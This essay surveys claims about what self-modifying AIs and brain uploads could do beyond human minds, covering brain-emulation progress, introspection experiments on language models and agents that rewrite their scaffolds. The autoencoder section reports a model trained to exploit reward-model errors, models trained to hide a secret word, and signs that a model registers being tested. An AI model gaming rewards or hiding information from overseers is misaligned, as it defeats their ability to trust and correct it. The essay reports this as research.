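# What a self-modifying AI or an uploaded mind could do that a human mind cannot

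## Digital minds and the claims made for them

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. The term covers both artificial intelligence (AI), which engineers build, and uploads, which would be made by copying a particular human brain into software. AI systems are in wide use, but no human upload exists.

Since the 1990s, writers on the future of AI have argued that a digital mind could do things that a human mind cannot. It might inspect its own workings, rewrite itself, recall any stored fact instantly, run as thousands of copies, or divide into branches that later rejoin. It might also lack the human habit of rationalising, or producing reasons for a conclusion reached on other grounds. These writers usually compare the digital mind with a baseline human, an unmodified person working alone. This understates what humans can do in one respect, since people seldom tackle hard problems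 without help.

### What today's AI systems consist of

Most leading AI systems are built on a language model, an AI trained to continue text. Its behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After training, developers usually leave the weights unchanged. When a user types a question, the model uses the weights to compute a temporary set of numbers, called activations, from the text, and it uses these to produce the next word. It then adds that word to the text and repeats the process.

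Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including the question, the chain of thought so far, and any documents the user has supplied. An agent is a model set to work through many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The scaffold is the ordinary program code, prompts and tools around the model that make it an agent. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a software fault. The scaffold puts the request into the context window, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and pastes the result back in. The model then writes another command, and the loop continues until the fault is fixed.

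Self-modification is a mind's deliberate change to its own code, weights or motives. A programmer can read a scaffold line by line, so an agent that rewrites its scaffold is doing something close to ordinary programming. But nobody wrote the weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do. A model with full access to its own weights might still be unable to identify which ones to change.

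### How the lists of advantages grew

In one of the early accounts, *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if computers matched the power of the brain before anyone understood intelligence well enough to program it. His answer was uploading. Researchers would first learn how small brain units, such as synapses or single cells, change state as they interact. They would then take a brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to "porting" software, or moving it to a new machine without rewriting it, which a programmer can do without understanding how the software works.

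Nobody, including the upload itself, would understand a mind of the kind Hanson described above its lowest level. It could still run faster than a brain, keep backups, travel down a communication line, and make copies that are ready for work at once, because none of this requires knowing how the mind works. Hanson expected people to keep much the same motives and abilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), began with a machine instead. In a near-book-length work on how to build a benevolent AI, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he repeated a list from his own earlier writing on "seed AI", an AI designed to improve itself. He supposed a general intelligence with access to its own source code, and asked what it could do:

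- design new senses, including a "codic cortex" that would perceive program code much as the visual cortex perceives a scene;
- blend deliberate and automatic thought, like a chess champion who wonders about a move and has a million positions checked in a fraction of a second;
- do without certain human failings, such as rationalising or clinging to one great idea;
- devote far more computing power to a mental process than the brain does;
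- record its own thinking and replay it in slow motion;
- build and repair its own concepts and skills on purpose;
- improve its own design, and use the better mind to find the next improvement.

Yudkowsky kept this list separate from the familiar strengths of computer programs. Programs do not get bored, they run through fixed procedures much faster than neurons can, and they do not make mistakes from distraction or lack of short-term memory. He wrote that all of this "has nothing to do with intelligence". He cautioned that a real AI would not necessarily have a calculator's strengths merely because it runs on similar hardware. Early language models fit this caution, since they got long multiplications wrong while running on chips that multiply without error. He also acknowledged that the seed AI list was conjecture, since nobody had built a seed AI.

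He returned to the subject in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a long chapter that reached print in 2007. Its third part discusses advantages that "minds-in-general" might have over evolved ones, especially recursive self-improvement, where each gain in ability helps the mind make the next. The opening part gives a reason to expect such advantages. Evolution cannot plan, so it keeps a new feature only if the feature is useful immediately, whereas a designer can change many parts at once for a later benefit. On this argument, much of the advantage comes from deliberate design, and running on a computer only makes the redesign practical. An upload would start with the evolved design, including its flaws.

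The fullest survey, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), came a decade later. It sorted the claims into four groups and examined what each depends on.

| Group | Advantages in Sotala's survey | What they mainly depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster thought; more processing in parallel; more memory | Continued progress in hardware |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms; new mental modules; editable motives | A mind that is easy to understand and modify |
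| Co-operation | Copying; perfect co-operation; better communication; sharing of skills | For copying, enough hardware; for the rest, mostly modifiable minds |
| Human handicaps | Freedom from misfiring rules of thumb, from human-centred assumptions about other minds, and from beliefs shaped by social advantage | An AI that never had the bias, or an upload able to edit it out |

Hardware advantages are the simplest group, but the gain from them can be smaller than it looks. A mind that thinks 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. But recent growth in computing power has come largely from adding parallel processors, and many tasks contain steps that must be done in sequence. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which a task speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel on *n* processors. If 90% of the task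 can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it just under ten times as fast as one. Extra processors may be more useful for tackling a larger problem or weighing more considerations at once.

Most of the table depends on Sotala's other condition, that minds be easy to modify. He thought an AI could meet it by design, because its builders could make it easy to understand and it could read its own design documents. Uploads seemed harder to modify, particularly if uploading arrived before a full science of the brain. He also took seriously the possibility that intelligence has no compact theory and is more like a collection of special-purpose tricks, in which case self-improvement might be slow for any mind. Later AI systems have not confirmed his view that AI could be made easy to modify by design. A language model is produced by training, and in that respect it resembles Hanson's ported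 brain more than Yudkowsky's readable source code.

### How far brain emulation has got

Claims about uploads assume that someone can make one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most thorough recent account of the science, follows earlier work in separating simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's behavior, and an emulation matches it by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Only an emulation would be an upload. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

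Emulating a brain requires recordings of the living brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome), and a working model that combines the two. Researchers have got furthest with small animals. They have about ten complete wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and models with simulated bodies reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but recordings capture only about half of its neurons at once. In larval zebrafish, recordings cover about 80% of the brain but are usually too slow to catch individual nerve impulses. As of autumn 2025, no team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously with single-cell resolution.

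The boldest claim concerns the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a wiring map of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, announced that his company had uploaded a fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) reported "91% behavior accuracy" using little more than the wiring map and a simple neuron model. A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding.

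Neuroscientists objected, and the details support them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the demonstration ran in a loop. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, switched on certain sensory neurons in the brain model, which then ran for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software then read a few hand-picked neurons and turned their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". A ready-made body model, which could already walk, carried out the command. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video, so a high score for fly-like behaviour is weak evidence about the brain model. Eon's technical write-up was much more modest than the announcement.

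The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes judging whether an upload has succeeded by looking inside the model. Its neurons should fire in the patterns found in a living fly, its internal compass should work in the same way, and it should carry the memories of one individual. A model without those memories is a generic fly. The memory test matters most for a human upload, because an upload is supposed to be a copy of a particular person.

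Part of the gap has since closed. In September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) described a map that covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, about 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run the full path from sensation to movement, and he wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. The best-known model of the whole fly brain, published in 2024, handles this by giving every neuron identical properties and scaling all the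 connections by a single number, found by trial and error. This crude model predicts some real responses to taste and touch, which is impressive, but it is far from a copy of a fly.

Nobody knows how much of the missing detail matters. One reader of the essay on Eon's fly argued that brains must tolerate a lot of error, as artificial neural networks do, so an imperfect upload might work well enough. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out, while a missing chemical pathway pushes the whole brain in one direction, much as a tiny dose of LSD does. The second argument seems stronger for anyone hoping to preserve a particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question as one that experiments on small animals have yet to settle.

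Mammal brains are still far from fully mapped. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest piece of human brain is about the same size, or roughly 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 identified cells. Images of an entire human brain at the necessary resolution would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

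Money and computing power may turn out to be smaller obstacles to uploading a human mind than recording and modelling its neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion just for people to check a mouse wiring map. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that AI tracing had cut the cost of checking to about that of taking the images, at least for cubic-millimetre samples. Physical limits make it unlikely that anyone will soon record every neuron in a living mammal's brain, so uploading a human would require inferring how each cell behaves from its structure and chemistry, which no one can yet do reliably. Most models also leave out the brain's chemical signalling, and few let connections grow and change as they do when an animal learns. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation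 "likely a few decades away".

### Four questions to ask of each claim

The lists mix claims of very different standing. Four questions help to sort them.

The ability to copy a digital mind follows almost directly from its being software, because anyone who can store the mind can duplicate it, given the hardware to run the duplicate. Useful self-modification requires the further assumption that the mind can work out which changes would help, and running on a computer does not by itself give a mind that ability.

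A claim about digital minds may hold for AIs, for uploads, or for both. An upload would begin with a human's boredom, loyalties and blind spots, while an AI might have none of these, or might have picked up some from the human writing it learned from. The two also differ in how far anyone can take them apart and redesign them.

Researchers can run experiments on AI systems, although an agent's success may owe as much to its scaffold as to its model. Claims about uploads rest only on arguments and on what psychology and neuroscience have found about human minds.

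The remaining question is what kind of problem the capability helps with, and how. It may improve accuracy, save time, lower the cost, or solve a problem that a baseline human could not solve with any amount of patience. A capability can provide one of these benefits without the others. A thousand copies of one mind could save a great deal of time by searching a large archive in an afternoon, but if the original misunderstood what to look for, every copy would too.

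## Self-access: can a mind read its own workings?

Self-access is a mind's ability to inspect its own states and mechanisms. People can report what they are looking at, whether they are hungry and what they have just decided. They are much less reliable at explaining how they reached the decision, and this weakness is the main reason to think a digital mind might do better.

### What people can tell about their own thinking

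*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which psychologists influenced people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely to write them usually moved towards the essay's position. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that they had changed their minds.

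In another study, passers-by judged items of clothing laid out in a row. The experimenters randomised the order, yet people strongly favoured whichever item lay furthest to the right. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often don't consult any memory of how they chose. Instead, they infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Their explanations are right when the real cause is obvious, but wrong when it is something odd, such as an item's position in a row. Philosophers still argue over how much this proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings of the clothing study, known as the stocking case, are mistaken about what introspection is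 supposed to report on. A shopper might be right that she liked the feel of the fabric without having any insight into what made her like it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed a test of whether people have special knowledge of their own minds: if they do, they should explain their behaviour better than observers who know only the general situation. Psychologists ran many such comparisons but could not agree on what the results meant, and the work stalled. Johansson, Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a more direct method, which they call choice blindness.

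In a 2005 study, participants looked at pairs of photographed faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. They caught no more than 26% of the swaps. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, analysed a second experiment, in which 80 participants each judged 15 pairs, three of them swapped, and caught 27.5% of the swaps. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of choices the participants had never made, using counts of word types and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences.

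The experiment shows that a fluent, detailed explanation is poor evidence of self-access, because people produce equally good ones for choices they did not make. The same caution applies to anything a language model writes about itself. However, a four-second choice between strangers' faces matters little to anyone, and people may well know more about why they married or changed jobs.

Nisbett and Wilson were looking for privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own states that an observer of the same inputs and behaviour could not have. For example, a hungry person does not have to infer their hunger from their face or complaints, as other people do.

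### Having the file, understanding it and using it

Yudkowsky thought that minds in general could have far better self-access than people have. He noted that people can think about their thoughts, but not about their individual neurons. They also cannot observe how a concept forms, how the mind allocates attention, why one thought follows another, how practice strengthens a skill, or how a memory is stored. Someone can remember a birthday party, but not the work of the hippocampus, the brain region that stored the memory.

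The claim that a digital mind could do better combines three abilities, and a mind could have some of them without the others. The easiest is access to its own files, because anyone who runs a digital mind can give it a complete copy of its code and weights or, for an upload, a list of every simulated neuron and connection.

Understanding the file is much harder, because nobody can tell how a model works just by reading its weights. An upload would be in the same position as a neuroscientist studying a scan of her own brain.

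The remaining ability is using that understanding in the middle of a thought. If engineers worked out how a model does addition and wrote it up, the model could read the write-up and pass an exam on it, but it would still be unable to observe how it was doing a particular sum at that moment. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares this ability to reflection, a feature of programming languages. Every program uses the values it holds in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. All language models use their activations, but it is an open question whether any of them can also obtain a description of its activations and act on it.

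So a digital mind gets only the file for free. Yudkowsky's claim needs the other two as well.

### Why a mind cannot fully predict itself

A mind that had its own file and understood it perfectly would still face limits, and they follow from short arguments.

A program can reproduce its own full text without having to contain an endless series of copies. This instruction shows how: *Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print themselves, and a program that can print its own text can also analyse it.

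Suppose there were a perfect forecaster, a program that reads the text of any other program faced with a choice between left and right, and always stops with the correct answer. We could then write a program called Contrary, which runs the forecaster on Contrary's own text and chooses the opposite of the forecast. The forecast would be wrong whether it was "left" or "right", so no perfect forecaster can exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

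The argument rules out less than it seems to, because it relies on Contrary's choice depending on the forecast. An outsider who ran a copy of Contrary and kept the result secret could predict its choice without error. A mind could also predict itself correctly almost all the time, as long as it was not trying to defy its own predictions. The limit applies to people too, since anyone who hears a forecast of their next move can do the opposite.

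A related limit is that a mind cannot fully simulate a decision as part of making it. Suppose the decision takes *T* steps of computation in all, and simulating each step takes at least one step. The simulation would take at least *T* steps and acting on the result at least one more, so the decision would take at least *T* + 1 steps, a contradiction. A mind can therefore simulate itself only roughly, in part, or after the fact from a record. It could also run a copy to see what the copy does, but on the same hardware this takes as long as making the decision.

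A mind often does not need to forecast its own choices, because it can make them. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI with a three-step plan, A, B and C, where A is useless unless B and C follow. The AI has to assume that after A it will go on to do B and C. It might predict another AI's behaviour by modelling that AI, but it expects to take its own next step partly because it intends to.

Experiments have found that language models can predict their own behavior to some extent, but researchers disagree about why. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reviews this work. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models to predict the same answers. The models predicted their own answers better than the other models did. Song and colleagues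 replied that models are good at predicting any model similar to them, and found that they had no further advantage when predicting themselves. In another test, researchers asked models which of two equally suitable rules they would follow in a given situation, and the models did little better than chance.

### Planting a concept in a language model

Asking a model about itself shows very little about whether it can read its own workings. One study found that a model could correctly report its own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes later work in which researchers asked a model to write either a "crazy" sentence or a "factual" one. The model tended to report a high temperature after the crazy sentence and a low one after the factual sentence, whatever the real setting, because it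 was judging from its own text, as any reader could.

Lindsey got round this problem by directly changing activations in Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and checking whether the models' reports changed to match. A model computes its activations in a series of stages called layers. Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and recorded the activations just before the reply. He did this for many words, then subtracted the average recording for the other words from the recording for one word. The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents what is distinctive about that word.

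To inject the concept, he added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model was answering a question. The new activation is *h* + *αv*, where *h* is the original activation, *v* is the concept vector and *α* sets the strength. He had told the model in the prompt that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and might or might not do so on a given trial. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

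Lindsey set four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model. A model that works out its state by reading its own earlier words does not count.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state before putting it into words. If someone stimulates a model to say "love" and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, it may have registered nothing beforehand.

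The yes-or-no question is meant to test the last two criteria. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, so it could not have learned of the injection from its own output. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best strength and in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. With no injection, the standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. To check whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

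Most trials still failed. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing unusual. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths the concept dominated its answers, and an injection of "dust" led it to claim that it could see a speck of dust. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 trials suggested real awareness. Newer Claude models have replaced both of these models, so the figures may be out of date.

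Another experiment comes closer to ordinary use, since people who use a language model through its programming interface can sometimes write the start of its reply. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random answer such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied that it had been an accident. He repeated the test with the concept of bread injected while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted word. The model now accepted "bread" as its own answer more often, and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the planted word had no such effect.

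This suggests that the model checks a planted word partly against its own earlier activations, which an outside reader could not do. The result also closely resembles choice blindness, in which a person accepts the wrong photograph and explains why they chose it. The model did the same with the wrong word after researchers altered its activations. It usually rejected the word when they hadn't, but a random word is much easier to spot than a swapped face.

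### What the models are detecting

Other researchers soon asked whether models know what has been injected or only that something has. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models' coherent answers reported an injection far more often than they named the right concept:

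| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of naming the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none. The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen said "apple" in about three-quarters of the 4,733 cases where it named a wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald also planted the concept word in the model's earlier reply, which improved naming more than it improved detection. They conclude that the model detects that something is odd and then guesses what it is, and that the guessing is helped because injecting a concept makes related words more likely anyway. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people invent an explanation for a real signal.

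Their controls also give reason for caution. At many layers, injection made Qwen just as likely to say that a different model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so it does seem to detect some of them, but a detection rate measured without such controls would exaggerate this ability.

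Singh and colleagues pointed out that every trial with altered activations in Lindsey's design also has unusual activations, so a model could pass by detecting unusualness alone. They added a third condition, "gaslight", in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept and nobody alters the activations directly. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which are not available for this kind of experiment outside Anthropic.

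On this reading, the model has something like a warning light. That is still privileged access, because the signal depends on activations that an outsider cannot see, and Singh and colleagues accept that the injection experiments meet this condition. But they deny that the experiments show the model representing its own states as its own, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would give the same answers. The objection seems right, though a reliable warning light could still be very useful to a problem-solver.

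The best evidence on how the detection works comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with 500 concepts. By default, certain components in the later layers, called gates, push the model towards answering "no". The layers just after the injection contain a very large number of other components, called evidence carriers, and an injected concept activates some of them. Each carrier responds to pushes in its own direction, and together they switch the gates off, so the model can answer "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied mostly on different, later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

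This is more complex than a single direction that makes the model say yes. But an anomaly detector would probably also contain components that each respond to one kind of unusual push, so the finding does not answer Singh and colleagues.

The ability to detect an injection comes from training that happens after a model has learned to continue text. A model with only that first stage of training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose training stages are all public, reliable detection first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

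Existing models may also be capable of more than they show. Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's activations that drives it to refuse requests. At one strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts that were not in the training set, with no false alarms. They also report that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections 95.5% of the time and name the concept 71.2% of the time, so Claude's 20% is not a ceiling. It is less clear that such training improves self-access in general. Singh and colleagues warn that it may just add a mechanism for this one task.

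### Control without being told what to control

Changing a state on purpose is a different ability from reading it. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence and told them either to think about aquariums or not to think about them while writing. The models' activations matched the concept of aquariums more strongly when they were told to think about it, but the match was slightly above normal even when they were told not to. People have similar trouble not thinking of something. The result may not show deliberate control, because the instruction names the concept and a model can succeed just by reacting to the word.

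Ji-An and colleagues reported that models can both predict and control labels that researchers derive from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict these labels equally well from the input text alone. When Singh's team scrambled the labels to break their link with meaning, the models' accuracy fell to nearly what they would get by always guessing the most common label.

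Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test, based on an experiment with people. In that experiment, a participant lies in a brain scanner and tries to make a circle on a screen grow. The circle's size depends on the participant's brain activity, but nobody explains how. People learn to produce the right activity by trial and error, and researchers have used the method to reduce fear responses.

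In the version for language models, the model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 rounds and received a score after each. A classifier computed the score from the model's activations, based on, for example, how positive the sentence seemed. Because the visible text never changed, an outsider could not tell what the score measured, and the model could raise it only by changing its activations. For comparison, other sessions rewarded the opposite quality or gave random scores.

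The four models tested showed no reliable control. On film-review sentences, the positive reading drifted upwards whichever score the model received, including the random one. A few settings showed statistically significant effects, but these were small and did not hold across models and datasets. The classifiers were right only 73.1% of the time on average, so the feedback was noisy, though brain scans are noisy too. People with a scanner seem to do better on this task than these models.

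### Reading activations with an outside instrument

A mind that is poor at introspection might still learn about itself from an instrument, as a patient learns from a scan. The most ambitious such instrument for language models is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

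It consists of two models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description in English. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activation is close to the original, which means that the description has to carry a lot of information. The usual score is

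1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, researchers used such an instrument to study Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The instrument's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how parts of the model influence its answer, confirmed this.

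The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly the same throughout training. They trust broad themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. But they based these rules on claims they could check against the text. Claims about what a model believes or intends matter most for self-access, and they are harder to check.

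Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the problem lies in the training goal. A description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a street address is enough to find a house but not to learn who lives there. They apply this to the finding that the descriptions often mentioned being tested when Claude had not said so. These mentions were more common in tests than in real use, and became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic. They accept that some internal state follows this difference, but that state might represent artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

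Editing a description and converting it back into an activation gives some evidence that the description's content matters. Claude had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the description to mention a mouse and pushed the activations in the corresponding direction, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that such edits show that a state influences the output but not that its description is correct.

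A better check is to look for facts that only the activations could reveal. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models that had been trained to keep a secret word. The autoencoder described how each model's activations differed from the original's, and in most cases this revealed the word. It also kept working on lightly retrained versions of a model, with a noticeable loss of quality only in the largest one. A mind that changes over time would otherwise need a new autoencoder after every change. The autoencoder did worse than the best existing methods at detecting models whose training had made them broadly misbehave. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a similar check, in which the autoencoder has to reveal things that the model can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an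 essay in English.

A scaffold could paste these descriptions into a model's context window, so that the model could read about its own activations as it worked. This would take a lot of computation, because the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation. It also reads only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. A model would have to choose which activations to inspect, and reading their descriptions would produce new, uninspected ones.

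An upload would start with a human's weak introspection, so it would probably need a tool for examining its own workings even more than an AI does. It would have a large advantage over a person in a scanner, because a computer could record every simulated neuron exactly. But someone would still have to build a tool to interpret those recordings, and nobody has tried to build one for a whole human brain.

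### What self-access would do for a problem-solver

The most obvious benefit is knowing when one is guessing. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, ten of which are wrong. A solver with no sense of its own uncertainty has to check every step. If it could mark 30 steps as doubtful, including eight of the wrong ones, it would find those eight with less than a third of the checking. The same signal would help it decide when to look something up and when to think longer.

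Language models have some of this ability. According to Lindsey's summary of earlier work, the probabilities that larger models assign to their answers are fairly well calibrated when the question is in a suitable format, so answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Researchers have also trained models to state their confidence in words and to decline questions they would get wrong. It is less certain that this counts as introspection. One study found that the mechanism a model uses to judge whether it knows about a person or thing seems to work separately from the one that retrieves the facts. This may not matter much for solving problems, as long as the judgement is accurate.

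A model may also know its own habits better than people know theirs. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for their features. The model could then report those weights without seeing any of its choices, and further training made its reports more accurate. The passers-by who judged the clothing could not name even one strong influence on their choice. The comparison is loose, though, because the model may have stored a fact about itself during training without observing anything while it was choosing.

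The strongest evidence for a practical gain comes from finding a faulty step, although so far the reader has been a different AI. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. It had learned, for example, to add chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to interview this model and find the cause of its odd behaviour. Agents with an autoencoder could do so without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. They were better at connecting a habit to its cause, but did not find significantly more of the odd habits. The same information might help a model to diagnose itself, if it reported what it found.

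The injection and neurofeedback experiments measured how well models could report and control their internal states. They did not test whether these abilities improved the models' work. A model that detects a planted concept one time in five, mostly when told to look, would get little help from that ability on a hard problem.

An accurate warning about a fault does not repair it. Anthropic's researchers found problems where Claude Opus 4.6's written calculations repeatedly gave the right answer, 24, but the model still wrote 48 as its final answer. They suspected that it had memorised similar problems with wrong answers during training. If so, the fault was in the model's weights, and it could correct the fault permanently only by changing them.

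## Self-modification: agents that rewrite their own code

Early writers on digital minds hoped that a mind could go beyond correcting its faults and give itself better algorithms, new mental abilities and more convenient motives, with each improvement helping it find the next. AI agents can now improve their work by rewriting their own scaffolds. They have had less success improving the training methods that produce a model's weights, and no experiment has clearly shown that an agent's improvements make it better at improving itself.

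### What writers hoped for

The simplest kind of self-modification replaces a slow method with a faster one. Sotala imagined an AI that reads a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it uses, then switches to that version. Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and about 43,000 from algorithms. But human researchers found those algorithms, and a planning problem is much better defined than thinking in general.

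A more ambitious idea is to add a mental module, a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of information. Yudkowsky's example was a sense for program code, which Sotala explains by analogy with vision. The light coming off a blue ball changes greatly between noon and sunset, but people still see the ball as blue because the visual system picks out what stays the same. A sense for code would similarly pick out what different-looking programs have in common. For example, two common programs compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One runs a loop that keeps adding the last two numbers, and the other uses a function that calls itself. A novice has to work out that they give the same results, but a mind with a sense for code would perceive this directly. Yudkowsky thought such a mind might program better than people even if its general intelligence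 were fairly primitive.

Language models have since become strong programmers by learning from large amounts of existing code. Neither their developers nor the models designed a special module for programming. Agents that rewrite themselves today mostly add tools, memory and search rules.

The third hope was that a mind could adjust its own motives. Yudkowsky suggested that if people could edit their own source code, they would make themselves enjoy the treadmill and feel less bored when doing their taxes. Sotala adds that procrastination, mental fatigue and burnout would also be worth removing. Someone would have to edit an upload's simulated brain to remove them.

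### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky calls a process weakly self-improving if its products build on one another while whatever makes them stays the same. In human culture, for example, each discovery makes others easier, so knowledge has grown faster and faster, but the brains making the discoveries have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, the products also improve whatever makes them. A mind that redesigned itself would then work on the next design with its improved abilities.

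Strong self-improvement can still level off. Suppose each improvement lets the mind find *r* more of the same size. The total, including the first improvement, is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2, so the feedback only doubles the original gain. The total grows without limit if *r* stays at 1 or more, but *r* could easily fall as the mind uses up the simplest improvements.

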